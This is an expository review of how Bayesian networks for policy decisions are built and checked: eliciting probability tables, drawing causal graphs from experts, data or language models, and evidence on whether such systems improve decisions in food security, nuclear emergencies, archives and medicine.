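For each combination of its parents' levels, a variable needs one fewer probability than it has levels. A variable with three levels and three three-level parents therefore needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 probabilities. (Blomaard and colleagues count 81, because they include the last one in each row, which follows from the others.) A fourth three-level parent raises the number to 162 and a fifth to 486. A table that needs 36 took a day in the Victoria study, and experts get tired and careless when they answer hundreds of similar questions.

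One way to reduce the work is to assume that each parent acts independently, so that the number of probabilities grows in proportion to the number of parents instead of exponentially. The simplest version, for yes-or-no variables, is noisy-OR, which gives each parent its own probability of producing the effect.

The invented table for food prices and household income shows how far off the assumption can be. In that table, 5% of households with adequate incomes are food insecure when prices are steady, and 10% are when prices jump. Among low-income households, 40% are food insecure when prices are steady. Under noisy-OR, the probability that a low-income household escapes food insecurity when prices jump is 0.60 × 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.57, so 43% would be food insecure. The figure in the table is 60%, because a price jump does more harm to households that were already short of money.

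This kind of interaction is common. In *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025), Drury, Barons and Smith say that the assumption is usually too strong for complex systems. They propose a looser version in which the analyst groups interacting parents together and assumes independence only between groups. Prices and income could form one group and distance to the shops another.

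### Filling a table from two rows

With InterBeta, a method that Steven Mascaro and Owen Woodberry published in 2022, experts assess only the best and worst rows of the table, and the method fills in the rest. It assumes that the levels of every variable have a natural order from bad to good.

Suppose food security has three levels and depends on income and physical access to shops, each of which is either good or poor. The experts say that when both are good, 70% of households are secure, 26% marginal and 4% insecure, and that when both are poor, 4% are secure, 26% marginal and 70% insecure. These figures are again invented.

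1. The software fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to each of these rows. Here the two numbers that set the curve's shape, α and β, are 3 and 1 for the best row and 1 and 3 for the worst.
2. Each remaining row gets a weight between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). If the experts say that income matters three times as much as access, good income with poor access gets 0.75 and the reverse gets 0.25.
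3. The software uses the weight to mix the two pairs of shape numbers. For a weight of 0.75, α is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 and β is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5.
4. It cuts each curve into three equal intervals, and the area in each one is the probability of that level.

| Income | Access | Weight | Insecure | Marginal | Secure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | 1 | 4% | 26% | 70% |
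| Good | Poor | 0.75 | 11% | 42% | 47% |
| Poor | Good | 0.25 | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| Poor | Poor | 0 | 70% | 26% | 4% |

Blomaard and colleagues tested how well such methods reproduce 34 tables that experts had already filled in, including tables from the Victoria and pollinator studies. The largest, from a network on polar bears, has 288 entries. For that table, the results below show how many values each method needed and how often the method's table agreed with the experts' table on a row's most likely level. Divergence measures the distance between the two tables and is zero when they are identical.

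| Method | Values needed | Divergence | Agreement on the most likely level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta with a weight for each parent | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| InterBeta with a weight for each row | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
| Ranked Nodes Method | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Functional Interpolation, best version | 32 | 0.25 | 63% |

Blomaard and colleagues recommend the version with one weight per parent, which needs 96% fewer values than the full table but picks a different most likely level in about one row in four. Asking experts about a middle row as well did not reliably help. In this version, the extra question raised the divergence from 0.13 to 0.65, although agreement on the most likely level improved slightly.

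These figures are a best case because a computer searched for the inputs that would best reproduce each finished table, whereas real experts would have to supply them without seeing it. The figures also measure closeness to the experts' own full table, which may be wrong. Blomaard and colleagues suggest that a short questionnaire could be more accurate than a long one because it would tire the experts less, but nobody has yet compared the two with real panels.

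Experts may also know little about the extreme rows, since few have studied households in the worst state on every factor. Blomaard and colleagues propose a variant, ExtraBeta, in which experts choose one good row and one bad row that they know about. It often works about as well as InterBeta, provided the two rows differ enough. In the Victoria table, this generally meant a good row with high income and a bad row with low income.

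### A language model as the panel

Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, replaced the experts with a language model. Their network represents whether people in India intend to consult a doctor of Ayurveda, a traditional form of medicine, about diabetes. It has eight variables and 99 probabilities, 54 of which are in the table for intention, a variable with four parent variables.

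Rahul and Chowdhury had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, invent 100 people of different ages, regions and occupations, then answer every question as each of them. For each probability, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers and averaged the rest. The survey took 8,601 requests and about two hours, and cost about $6.

Rahul and Chowdhury checked their probability tables against eleven predictions from theories of health behaviour, for example that people with more confidence in their ability to follow a treatment are more likely to intend to use it. Seven predictions held, three failed and one was inconclusive. They did not compare the probabilities with real experts' answers, a survey of real patients or anyone's actual behaviour. They also drew 100,000 simulated people from the network, but the sample could only reproduce the network's own probabilities.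 They acknowledge that the lack of real-world validation is the method's most fundamental limitation.

Agreement with theory is a weak test, because the model's training data probably covered these theories. A network can also match theory on an observed pattern but imply the opposite about the effect of an intervention. For example, theory correctly predicted that people in the network under strong social pressure would be less likely to intend to consult an Ayurvedic doctor: 43% of them have a high intention, compared with 53% of everyone. But when Rahul and Chowdhury set social pressure to high for the whole population, the share with a high intention rose to 61%, and this is the result a provider would act on.

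The one hundred invented people also all come from the same model, so their answers are not independent. If the model gives too little weight to confidence, all of them will tend to repeat the mistake, and dropping the extreme answers will not remove it.

Calibration questions could test a language model the same way they test human experts. Rongen and colleagues mention a 2022 study that treated COVID-19 forecasting models as experts and used the Classical Model to weight them by comparing their forecasts with what happened. The answers would have to be absent from the language model's training data, so questions based on unpublished surveys, like those in Victoria, would work well. The results would show whether to include the model's answers with the human experts' and how much weight to give them.

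## Who should draw the graph: experts, data or language models

Calibration questions can reveal that an expert's probabilities are poor, but there is no comparable test for people who draw graphs, because very few arrows have a known answer to check against. The Causal DAG working group's *Building Causal Graphs for Applied Research* notes that the literature on the theory of causal graphs is extensive, but that much less has been written on how to make one from expert knowledge, published evidence or data.

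### The case for experts

Barons and colleagues relied on experts for the UK graph because complete data are rare and officials can defend arrows they recognise. They add that an automatic search needs a rule for scoring graphs, and that choosing that rule is technically difficult.

A scoring rule gives a graph a higher score the more probable it makes the recorded data, then deducts a penalty for every number in the graph's probability tables. Without the penalty, a graph with every possible arrow would always score highest. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 records, and an arrow from income to food-bank use would add two numbers to the tables and improve the fit by five points. Under the Akaike criterion, which deducts one point per number, the analyst would keep the arrow. Under the Bayesian information criterion, which deducts half the natural logarithm of the number of records, or about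 4.6 points per number, the analyst would drop it. Both rules are standard, and a council would struggle to explain to residents why it had picked one over the other.

Drury and Smith (2024), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments*, make a similar case from their work with British police on models of criminal plots, such as vehicle attacks. Much of the data on a plot arrives only after the attack has happened or the police have stopped it, so Drury and Smith get the graph from officers before looking at past cases and use any data afterwards to adjust it. They also argue that a graph lasts longer than its probabilities because people can support it with reasoned argument. For example, the reasons why a low income leads to food insecurity change much more slowly than the share of households on low incomes, which changes every year.

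### What experts miss

If twelve officials have all read the same reports, their agreement is little more evidence than one official's opinion. Their agreement also doesn't test whether an arrow in the graph is right, because an arrow represents a claim about what would happen if somebody changed a variable, and perhaps none of them has seen that happen.

*Customised Structural Elicitation* (Wilkerson and Smith, 2018) describes drawing graphs of food insecurity with American advocates and policy experts. Wilkerson and Smith found that expert groups tend to think only of quantities that somebody already measures. People with first-hand experience of food insecurity may name other causes, such as personal trauma. Similarly, nobody thought of including cooking equipment in the Warwickshire graph until researchers spoke to people who had gone short of food.

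The rules of the graph can also exclude things that experts know. In one example, the graph had an arrow from food insecurity to long-term health. An advocate pointed out that illness and medical bills leave families with less money for food. An arrow from health back to income would create a loop, which the rules forbid. Modellers often ignore such a remark, but they can instead draw each variable once per period, as with prices and quantities, or use a type of graph that allows links without a direction.

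Good questions remind experts of some of what they forget. Wilkerson and Smith suggest turning each missing arrow into a question in ordinary language, such as whether knowing a neighbourhood's disposable income would help you predict its level of benefits. An expert might then realise that income determines who is eligible, and the modeller would add the arrow. Such questions cannot uncover a cause that none of the participants knows about.

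The method also needs a group that wants to agree. Barons and colleagues had one in Warwickshire, but they note that many public bodies, especially in health, work more like a court, with advocates arguing for and against each policy. They say a system of this kind can at best support one side of such an argument.

### Why data often cannot fix the direction of an arrow

Suppose a survey records each household's income, food security and health (all figures are invented). One household in five has a low income. Half of the low-income households are food insecure, compared with 5% of the others. Poor health affects 40% of food-insecure households and 15% of secure ones, whatever their income. The following graphs all fit these records perfectly, but they give different predictions for a scheme that guarantees everyone an adequate income:

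| Graph | Food insecure now | Food insecure with the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income → food insecurity → health | 14% | 5% |
| Health → food insecurity → income | 14% | 14% |
| Income ← food insecurity → health | 14% | 14% |

Each graph implies that once we know whether a household is food insecure, knowing its income doesn't help us predict its health. No graph has any other implication that the records could contradict. If we follow the arrows from income to health, the probability of a low income, food insecurity and poor health together is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4%. Starting from health gives 0.185 × 0.303 × 0.714, which is also 4%. The two calculations agree for every other combination too, so more records would not help us choose between the graphs.

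The records rule out one arrangement, in which income and health both cause food insecurity and have no other connection. Income and health would then be unrelated across the whole population, but 27.5% of the low-income households have poor health, compared with 16.25% of the others. Data can therefore sometimes identify arrows that meet at a shared effect. The 25 possible graphs of three variables fall into eleven groups, and ordinary records cannot distinguish between graphs in the same group.

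To go further, an analyst needs more information, such as experimental results or the order in which things happened. A cash scheme with recipients chosen by lottery would settle the question in the table.

A short data series leaves even the presence of an arrow in doubt. The UK food-security system has sixteen nodes and eleven yearly records. To test for an arrow, an analyst usually checks whether two variables still move together when others are held constant. With eleven records and four other variables held constant, the correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Holding all fourteen others constant is impossible because they outnumber the records. Sixteen nodes also make 120 pairs, so even if nothing were related, about six pairs would look related at the usual 5% level. There are about 8 × 10⁴⁶ ways to connect sixteen nodes with arrows without forming a loop.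 Drury and colleagues note that learning a graph takes even more data than learning its probabilities, and the team barely had enough for the probabilities.

### Three graphs of food security in rural South Africa

Household surveys have far more records. Eyre, House and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa*, used such a survey to draw three graphs of the same system, one from experts, one from data and one from both. The survey covers Agincourt, a poor rural area near the border with Mozambique, where researchers have visited every household each year since 1992. By 2011 it included 90,000 people. In 2015, residents who advise the research unit said that food insecurity was widespread and that they were frustrated at not knowing where an intervention might help.

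The researchers searched the literature for causes of food insecurity, then for causes of those causes. They kept fourteen variables that they had data on, including employment, education, child grants, access to water and the use of wild foods. They counted a household as food secure if it had enough to eat over the past year. They ordered the variables from the most remote causes to food security itself, and allowed no arrow to run from a later variable to an earlier one.

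- For the expert graph, members of the residents' group went through the list together in October 2016. For each variable, they imagined knowing everything earlier in the list about a household except one fact, and said whether learning that fact would change their view.
- For the data graph, an algorithm tested which variables were still related when others were held constant, using records of 11,739 households. The agreed order gave each link its direction.
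- For the combined graph, the researchers took the experts' graph as a starting point and refined it with the data.

They used the survey to fill in the probability tables in all three cases, then tested how well each network predicted which households were food secure. In the last column below, zero is the score for predicting the average risk for every household.

| Source of the graph | Average squared error (lower is better) | Reward compared with the average risk (higher is better) |
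| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 0.1321 | −1.9004 |
| Data | 0.0851 | −0.0270 |
| Both | 0.0846 | 0.0057 |

The combined graph did best, but it barely beat a forecast that used no information about individual households. Even this lead is doubtful, because the researchers learned the graph from all 11,739 households, including the ones they later used as test cases. This favours the two graphs that used data.

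The ranking also depends on which mistakes matter more. In a further test, 113 of 1,175 households were food insecure. The combined network identified 69 of them and wrongly flagged 445 secure households, while the experts' network identified 79 and wrongly flagged 492. The experts' graph is therefore the better choice for a charity that would rather visit 47 more secure households than miss ten insecure ones.

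Socio-economic status was the strongest determinant in the combined network, followed by employment. But knowing a household's socio-economic status removed only about 2% of the uncertainty about its food security. In the experts' network, the use of wild foods and the amount of local vegetation were the strongest determinants.

Eyre and colleagues then used each network to simulate interventions. Higher socio-economic status had a strong effect in every network. More employment made households less food secure in the experts' and data networks, contrary to other studies, but slightly more food secure in the combined one. Child grants and the sale of crops and livestock made little difference. In the combined network, no arrows leave the node for child grants, so changing the grants cannot affect food security. A government that relied on this network would conclude that it could abolish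 the grants without reducing food security.

In all three networks, using more wild foods made households less food secure. The researchers suspect that the arrow points the wrong way, because hungry households go foraging. None of the three methods could have drawn it the other way, because the agreed order put food security last, where it could not cause anything. The order came from a literature search, so a mistake at that stage affected both the experts and the algorithm.

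They checked the arrows by comparing the simulated interventions with the results of real projects in other low- and middle-income countries, but many of those projects were not controlled studies, and some defined food security differently. In March 2017 they also asked a new group of residents about 34 of the more than 8,000 independences implied by the experts' graph, choosing ones that seemed counter-intuitive. The new group rejected 11 and left two unanswered. For example, it disagreed with the original group's view that the gender of the head of the household affected nothing else.

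Eyre and colleagues call the graph quite robust on this evidence. The statements were chosen to be hard to believe, which counts in the graph's favour, but a third of those answered were still rejected, which leaves many arrows in dispute. Both groups also lived in the same area, so they could share blind spots.

### Graphs of a new disease

Residents of Agincourt had years of experience to draw on. In *Causal knowledge engineering* (2024), Mascaro, Wu and colleagues describe drawing graphs of COVID-19 between March and July 2020, when there was very little experience of the disease or reliable data about it. Their graphs covered testing and diagnosis, the early course of infection, and the complications of severe illness, but not the spread of the disease, which many others were modelling.

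Lockdowns forced them to hold every workshop online. The experts changed as the questions changed, although more were available than usual because they were stuck at home and wanted to help. The work went in repeated rounds:

1. The modellers read the literature, questioned experts and wrote a dictionary that defined each variable.
2. They drew the graphs and gave each influence a rough, qualitative strength, so that the networks could produce results.
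3. They showed the experts how the networks behaved and corrected anything that looked wrong.
4. They revised the graphs as new studies, data and opinions arrived, which was often, and not all of the new information was reliable.

They also filled gaps by reasoning from other diseases. If the infection can put the virus into the blood, and viruses in the blood can damage organs directly, then this infection may damage organs directly. Such reasoning is useful when nobody has observed the whole chain, but it can fail. For example, a small voucher raises a family's food budget, and a big enough food budget ends food insecurity, but the voucher may not raise the budget enough.

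An integrating decision support system needs one agreed structure, but Mascaro and colleagues' approach can store several graphs side by side, even contradictory ones. This suits a period when experts have good reasons to disagree, though somebody still has to choose a graph before scoring a policy. The team began by collecting causal knowledge because it had no data and no particular user in mind. It now recommends doing this before building a model for a specific use in many situations that are not emergencies. The graphs were meant only as raw material for later models, so they were not tested on a decision.

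### Do separately drawn graphs agree?

Few studies report how much separate groups agree on a graph, and the 21 out of 32 answers in Agincourt may be the closest we have to an agreement rate for food security. Comparisons between experts and algorithms are more common. In *A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation in an Intelligent Tutoring* (2013), researchers built one network of students' misconceptions with experts and learned others from students' test answers. The learned networks gave numerical results comparable to those of the expert network. But the experts already knew the patterns in those test answers in detail, so the two methods were not independent.

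### Language models as draughtsmen

Language models can propose a graph from a list of variables alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's o3 the name, description and distribution of each variable and asked for a whole graph in one reply. The model had to list the arrows in two formats, and a program rejected the reply if the lists differed or the arrows formed a loop. When data were available, a second model, GPT-4.1, improved the graph step by step. At each step it received the small changes that scored best on the Bayesian information criterion, and either chose one or stopped.

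The researchers compared the results with published networks and counted one error for each arrow they would need to add, remove or reverse to match the published graph. They averaged the language models' errors over five runs. A graph with no arrows would have as many errors as the published graph has arrows, so the second column below also serves as a baseline.

| Network | Arrows in the published graph | Language model, no data | Search algorithm, 100 records | Language model, 100 records |
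| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Child (heart disease in babies) | 25 | 21.6 | 20 | 18 |
| Insurance (car insurance) | 52 | 35.6 | 54 | 40.2 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 41.8 | 50 | 35.4 |
| Hailfinder (severe storms) | 66 | 76.8 | 72 | 75 |

The language models usually beat the search algorithm, but on the larger networks their graphs were only moderately closer to the published one than an empty graph was, and on Hailfinder they were further away. Adding 100 records made the perfect graph of Asia worse, probably because so few records contain hardly any cases of the network's rare conditions. With 250 records, the errors fell to one. The earlier *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarin, 2024) used one model to invent a panel of varied experts and other models to answer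 in those roles until they agreed. With GPT-4, this panel made 52 errors on Insurance, the same as an empty graph, and 60 on Alarm.

Still, a draft graph with mistakes can save experts a lot of time compared with starting from scratch. Language models have also improved a great deal since these tests.

The published graphs may have been in the models' training text, since researchers have reprinted Asia and Alarm for decades. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving o3 only the variables' names, only their descriptions, or everything in a shuffled order. Errors on Hailfinder rose from 77 to between 98 and 120, and the researchers concluded that the model reasons about the variables rather than recalling the graph. This does not rule out memorisation, because a model that had memorised a graph would also reproduce it less accurately with fewer cues. Given only the names, o3 still drew Asia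 perfectly and made just two more errors on Alarm.

Obscure networks make a better test, and Zhang and colleagues also tried three from a recent collection, with mixed results. On a network about disputes, the language model without data made 15.6 errors and the search algorithm made 30.8. On one about the consequences of COVID-19, the model made 45 and the algorithm 32.6. These networks came from published articles, so even they may not have been new to the model.

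The published graphs may also be wrong about the world. Experts drew many of them, so a low error often means that the language model agrees with one team of people. The test records are usually simulated from the published network, which guarantees that the graph is correct for those records and that there are no hidden causes, but neither is guaranteed for a council's data.

### Judging a graph by the policy it recommends

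No published study appears to have compared graphs by the policy each leads to. Counting wrong arrows is a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues' measure ignores arrow directions that data cannot settle, so it counts no errors between a graph in which income causes food insecurity and one in which food insecurity causes low income. Yet a council's income guarantee would cut food insecurity by nine percentage points under the first graph and have no effect on it under the second.

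In *ANCHOR*, Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) have a language model build a small network for each question. They judge the network by the probabilities it produces, which goes further than counting arrows. But the arrows run from the outcome to the evidence for it, so the networks can estimate how likely something is but cannot predict the effect of a policy.

The closest work to testing graphs by their consequences comes from medicine. Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024) drew causal graphs in several ways to estimate whether taking a placebo regularly prevented deaths in a trial of heart drugs. Patients who take their pills regularly differ from those who don't, and a graph shows which differences to adjust for. The placebo had no effect, so any effect that remains after adjustment is an error. *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?* tested algorithms used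 by novices on the same trial. In complex analyses that followed patients over time, the algorithms' choices left more bias than the experts' did.

A council can score its policies under each rival graph without waiting for such tests, and *Methods in causal inference part 1 causal diagrams and confounding* gives researchers similar advice. If the rankings differ, the council can work out how sure it needs to be about the cause of food insecurity. If it counts the cost of the income guarantee as equal to a four-point rise in food insecurity, the guarantee is worth having when the probability that income is the cause exceeds 4/9, or 44%. Experts who put that probability at 60% and at 95% should therefore choose the same policy, even though they disagree about the graph.

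Researchers could also test graphs directly with completed randomised trials of policies. Specialists, residents, algorithms and language models would each draw a graph without seeing the results, and an analyst would fill in each graph's tables from data collected before the trial. The best graph would rank the policies in the same order as the trial's results. Those results would have to be newer than the language models' training data.

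## Do these systems help people decide?

Even a network that ranks policies correctly may not help people decide. People may reason better with it but never use it at work, and an organisation may use it for years without getting better results. Researchers have tested the effect on reasoning in controlled experiments, but evidence on results is scarce and comes almost entirely from medicine.

### Solving puzzles with a network

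IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid four university teams to build software that would help analysts reason. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the results, an online tool that small groups of non-specialists use to build a Bayesian network together. The groups explore the problem, choose variables, draw arrows, enter probabilities, try out scenarios and write a report. At each step, members work alone and see each other's work only after publishing their own. They stay anonymous so that the most opinionated people have less influence.

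In one training puzzle, 1% of Olympic swimmers take banned drugs. The test misses 5% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of clean athletes. When a swimmer called Sam tests positive, the probability that she cheated is 0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 32%. A second positive sample raises it to 96%. Then Sam's doctor confirms that she was taking an approved medicine that can trigger the test, and the probability falls to 49%, below the 98% required for a ban.

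Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly divided 256 adults into 25 teams using BARD and 58 individuals using Google's office software. Over five weeks, participants worked on three puzzles, two of which contained a known trap. In Kernel Error, confirming one cause should make another less likely. In Cyberattack, pieces of evidence depend on each other, so together they are weaker than they seem. The individuals also learned pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every puzzle exactly. Markers scored the written reports against a checklist.

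| Puzzle | BARD teams, share of points | Individuals, share of points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking and Cancer | 57% | 27% |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 47% | 23% |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 62% | 18% |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 23% | 10% |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 34% | 19% |

The gaps were between 1.4 and 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores, far above IARPA's initial target of 0.25.

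However, the trial compared teams with individuals, and teams have an advantage whatever software they use. About five members of each team took part each week. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five people scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A team that always submitted its best member's report could therefore produce between half and four-fifths of the measured gap without any help from BARD. Korb and colleagues did not test teams with ordinary software, partly for lack of money. They may be right that such teams were highly unlikely to beat BARD's, but BARD's lead over them could have been much smaller.

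Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, avoided this problem by testing a single-user version of BARD. They brought 59 people into a laboratory for two days and gave about half of them the software and the rest a blank Word document. The BARD users earned 48% of the points and the others 32%, a gap of 0.85 standard deviations. On questions where people had to give a probability, the scores were 48% and 20%. Some of the gain may come from training, since the BARD users had 3.5 hours of it and the others 1.5.

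The teams using BARD in Korb and colleagues' trial earned 41% of the points, less than the solo users in the laboratory. The gap between people with and without BARD was still twice as large in the team trial, because those without it earned only 17%, compared with 32% in the laboratory. Korb and colleagues take the larger gap as evidence that working in groups helps, but better evidence comes from another experiment by the BARD team. People saw graphs that they believed their teammates had drawn and then revised their own, and the revised graphs were substantially closer to the correct one.

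All these puzzles are easier than policy in ways that matter for the scores. They supply every probability, mention every relevant variable and have a correct answer. A network, which Korb and colleagues compare to a calculator, combines people's beliefs accurately but does not check them. If a team left the medicine out of Sam's graph, the probability would stay at 96%, but the puzzle mentions the medicine. The invented council was not told about hardship, so a team entering its grant records into BARD would get the arithmetic right and still reject the grant.

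The experiments support using networks for the arithmetic, which people do badly without help. They do not test whether networks help groups choose better variables or estimate probabilities more accurately for a real problem. Korb and colleagues list probability estimation as work still to do.

The experiments also show that it is hard to keep people at this kind of task. Nearly half of the participants in the team trial dropped out, even though they were paid. IARPA's own trial of the four systems relied on volunteers with little compensation, and so many left that the agency stopped it without getting any useful data.

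### RODOS and the need for reasons

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, European governments responded to the fallout in often conflicting ways, which confused the public. Several institutes then began to build RODOS, a shared decision-support system for nuclear emergencies. Smith and colleagues, one of whom worked on RODOS, later developed their theory of panels in response to its shortcomings.

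In the early 1990s, the International Chernobyl Project held five decision conferences with people who had been involved in choosing protective measures. It found that the usual cost-benefit analysis left out things that mattered to them. The builders of RODOS therefore gave it methods that break a strategy's score down by factor. Smith and colleagues reproduce a sample of the output:

| Strategy | People relocated | People protected by other means | Fatal cancers averted | Hereditary effects averted | Cost (billion roubles) |
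| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2_2 | 706,000 | 0 | 3,200 | 500 | 28 |
| SL2_10 | 160,000 | 546,000 | 1,700 | 260 | 17 |
| SL2_20 | 20,000 | 686,000 | 650 | 100 | 15 |
| SL2_40 | 3,000 | 703,000 | 380 | 60 | 14 |

The table shows trade-offs that a single score would hide. Moving from SL2_40 to SL2_20 costs 1 billion roubles and averts 270 more fatal cancers, or about 3.7 million roubles each. Going on to SL2_10 costs only 1.9 million for each further cancer averted, and going from there to SL2_2 costs 7.3 million. On cancers and cost alone, SL2_20 is never the best choice, because anyone willing to pay 3.7 million per cancer averted to reach it should also pay 1.9 million per cancer to go on to SL2_10. It makes sense only for someone who highly values sparing 140,000 people from relocation.

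The system handled uncertainty less well. Its modules covered the release of radioactive material, its spread through the air, and the exposure of people, animals and plants. Some modules gave probabilities, others used fuzzy logic, and many gave a single forecast. Each module passed only its averages to the next, because calculating the full uncertainty would have taken too much computing and nobody knew which formula could properly combine the judgements of separate groups of scientists.

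Averages can be dangerous when a decision depends on a threshold. In an invented example, a plume is equally likely to reach a northern town or a southern one, and will deliver a dose of 60 units to whichever it reaches. The authorities evacuate any town where they expect a dose above 50. The average dose is 30 in each town, so a system given only the averages would recommend evacuating neither, although one of them is certain to receive 60.

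Smith and colleagues also cite research showing that decision-makers reject a system's suggestions if it doesn't explain them, even when the suggestions are accurate. This is understandable, because users who see only a score cannot tell whether the system is accurate.

### A risk model that archivists use

DiAGRAM, a later system from the Warwick group, estimates the risk that an archive will lose its digital records. The National Archives, which keeps the UK government's records, developed it with the University of Warwick and five other archives. Experts supplied probabilities that were missing from the data. An archivist answers questions about nine inputs, including storage media, copies, flood risk and staff skills. According to The National Archives' *DiAGRAM* page, this takes about 45 minutes if the information is available.

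The tool gives two probabilities and does not combine them. Renderability is the chance that a file will still open in a usable form. Intellectual control is the chance that the archive knows what the file is, where it came from and how people may use it. In the benchmarks in Underdown's *Case study*, an organisation that relies on simple commercial backup gets 38% for renderability and 6% for intellectual control, and an established national archive gets 61% and 68%.

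Archivists using the prototype had to enter percentages directly, for example for their staff's technical skill, and they found this very difficult. In the current version, they rate their archive on checklists that the profession already uses, and the system converts the ratings into percentages.

Underdown reports that The National Archives used the results in its bids to the government's spending reviews in 2020 and 2021, and found them extremely useful for showing why it needed more investment. Its staff also modelled the effect of flat funding while costs rose. They assumed that the budget would lose 5% of its value each year, leaving 90.25% after two years, and that skills would decline in proportion. This baseline is more realistic than the food-security system's, which keeps every variable at its observed value.

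Nicola Steele, an archivist at the Grosvenor Estate, a private company, tried the tool on records in her employer's document-management system. When she changed only her answers on information management, to reflect improvements she hoped to make, the score for renderability rose from 3% to 30%. She thought senior managers would find the charts most useful.

This result does not fit the published graph. In The National Archives' description, information management affects renderability only through integrity, the assurance that a file has not changed since it entered the archive. In the published default probability table, losing integrity lowers the chance of preserving a file's data from 100% to about 72% when nothing else has gone wrong. Improving information management could therefore multiply renderability by at most 1/0.72, or about 1.4, raising Steele's 3% to about 4%. She may have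 used an earlier version, or the description may be missing an arrow.

People who use a tool to ask for money have a reason to choose favourable inputs. DiAGRAM lets users replace the default probabilities, but its reports list their answers and any tables they changed, so a funder can check for this. To keep users' models confidential, the tool does not store them on its server, so The National Archives cannot routinely compare users' scores with the files they later lose. Underdown, who belonged to the core project team, does not say whether the model changed how much money the government awarded.

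### Why hospitals rarely use networks

Researchers have published thousands of papers proposing Bayesian networks for medicine. Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, asked why so few reach patients. They had already found, in an earlier review, that none of the tools they looked at was in use in front-line care. This time they read 116 papers from 2012 to 2018, describing 111 systems, and grouped the obstacles the papers mentioned:

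- the data are poor, incomplete or stored in incompatible ways
- doctors resist new technology, especially if it interrupts their work or threatens their autonomy
- the model lacks credibility with them
- nobody has shown that it improves care
- its predictions are not accurate enough
- nobody has shown that it works on other populations

The papers rarely discussed obstacles, and even more rarely linked one to a remedy. They described the benefits in much more detail. Kyrimi and colleagues think this lack of attention to obstacles very likely explains the gap between research and use.

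They also observe that doctors will not use a system that rarely changes their decisions, however accurate it is.

The review is limited to what developers wrote. It includes no interviews with doctors, and it may miss networks that hospitals or companies use without publishing anything about them. But the problems have lasted. In 2025, Drury and colleagues still described poor data as a major barrier in medical research. They also quoted UK government guidance that formal elicitation from experts is "costly in time and resource", which would deter a small council as much as a hospital.

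### Results with and without a system

The best evidence on results also comes from medicine. Doctors usually have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory identifies the bacteria, and in 20% to 50% of cases they choose the wrong one. TREAT is a Bayesian network that advises them. In a randomised trial, it increased the share of patients who got an appropriate antibiotic, shortened hospital stays and reduced the use of broad-spectrum drugs (Leibovici, Kariv and Paul, 2013, *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT*). The trial was too small to show whether fewer patients died within a month.

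Other kinds of decision software have done less well. In a trial across 30 Cambodian health centres, researchers gave half of them an algorithm that advised on antibiotics for fever. *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* reports that 56.1% of patients at those centres got antibiotics, compared with 60.5% at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the algorithm advised against antibiotics, 45.6% of patients got them anyway. Because people can override the advice, a trial has to measure what they do as well as what the system recommends.

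No study appears to have compared councils that had scores for public policies with similar councils that did not, either in the choices they made or in what happened to their residents.

One reason is that such a study would have to be very large. If a system persuaded a quarter of councils to switch to a policy that cuts food insecurity from 10% to 9% of households, the average reduction across all councils using the system would be a quarter of a percentage point. Detecting that reliably would take a survey of about 220,000 households in each group, over thirteen times as many as DWP interviews in a year. The survey would need to be larger still if households in the same council resemble each other.

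A feasible study would look at decisions instead, as the TREAT trial did. Officials would record their preferred policy before and after seeing the scores, which would show how often the scores changed their minds. The comparison group should have the same experts, data and hours of discussion, but no network, because a well-run meeting may improve decisions on its own. Researchers would have to judge the choices by something other than the system's own scores, since those would favour the policies it recommended. They could use policies that randomised trials had already tested, and hide the trial results from both groups.

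If enough councils adopted a system, researchers could also introduce it in a random order and compare councils already using it with those still waiting. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of research related to nursing, includes a trial of this kind on sepsis alerts. The main measure of early treatment was almost the same in both groups, at 39.0% and 38.9%. The review also covers a Bayesian network that warned nurses about patients at risk of falling. Researchers could not randomise its use, so they tracked wards with the tool and matched wards without it, before and after its introduction.

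### One score and several opinions

Critics of these systems object that a single score hides disagreement. Suppose half of a council's advisers rate a voucher scheme at 90 and half at 30, while all of them rate benefits advice at 60. Both options average 60, even though the advisers disagree sharply about the voucher scheme. Kutej and Rass (2026) make a similar complaint about risk assessments in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*. They say many assessments reduce uncertainty to single probabilities without showing the possible range or the assumptions.

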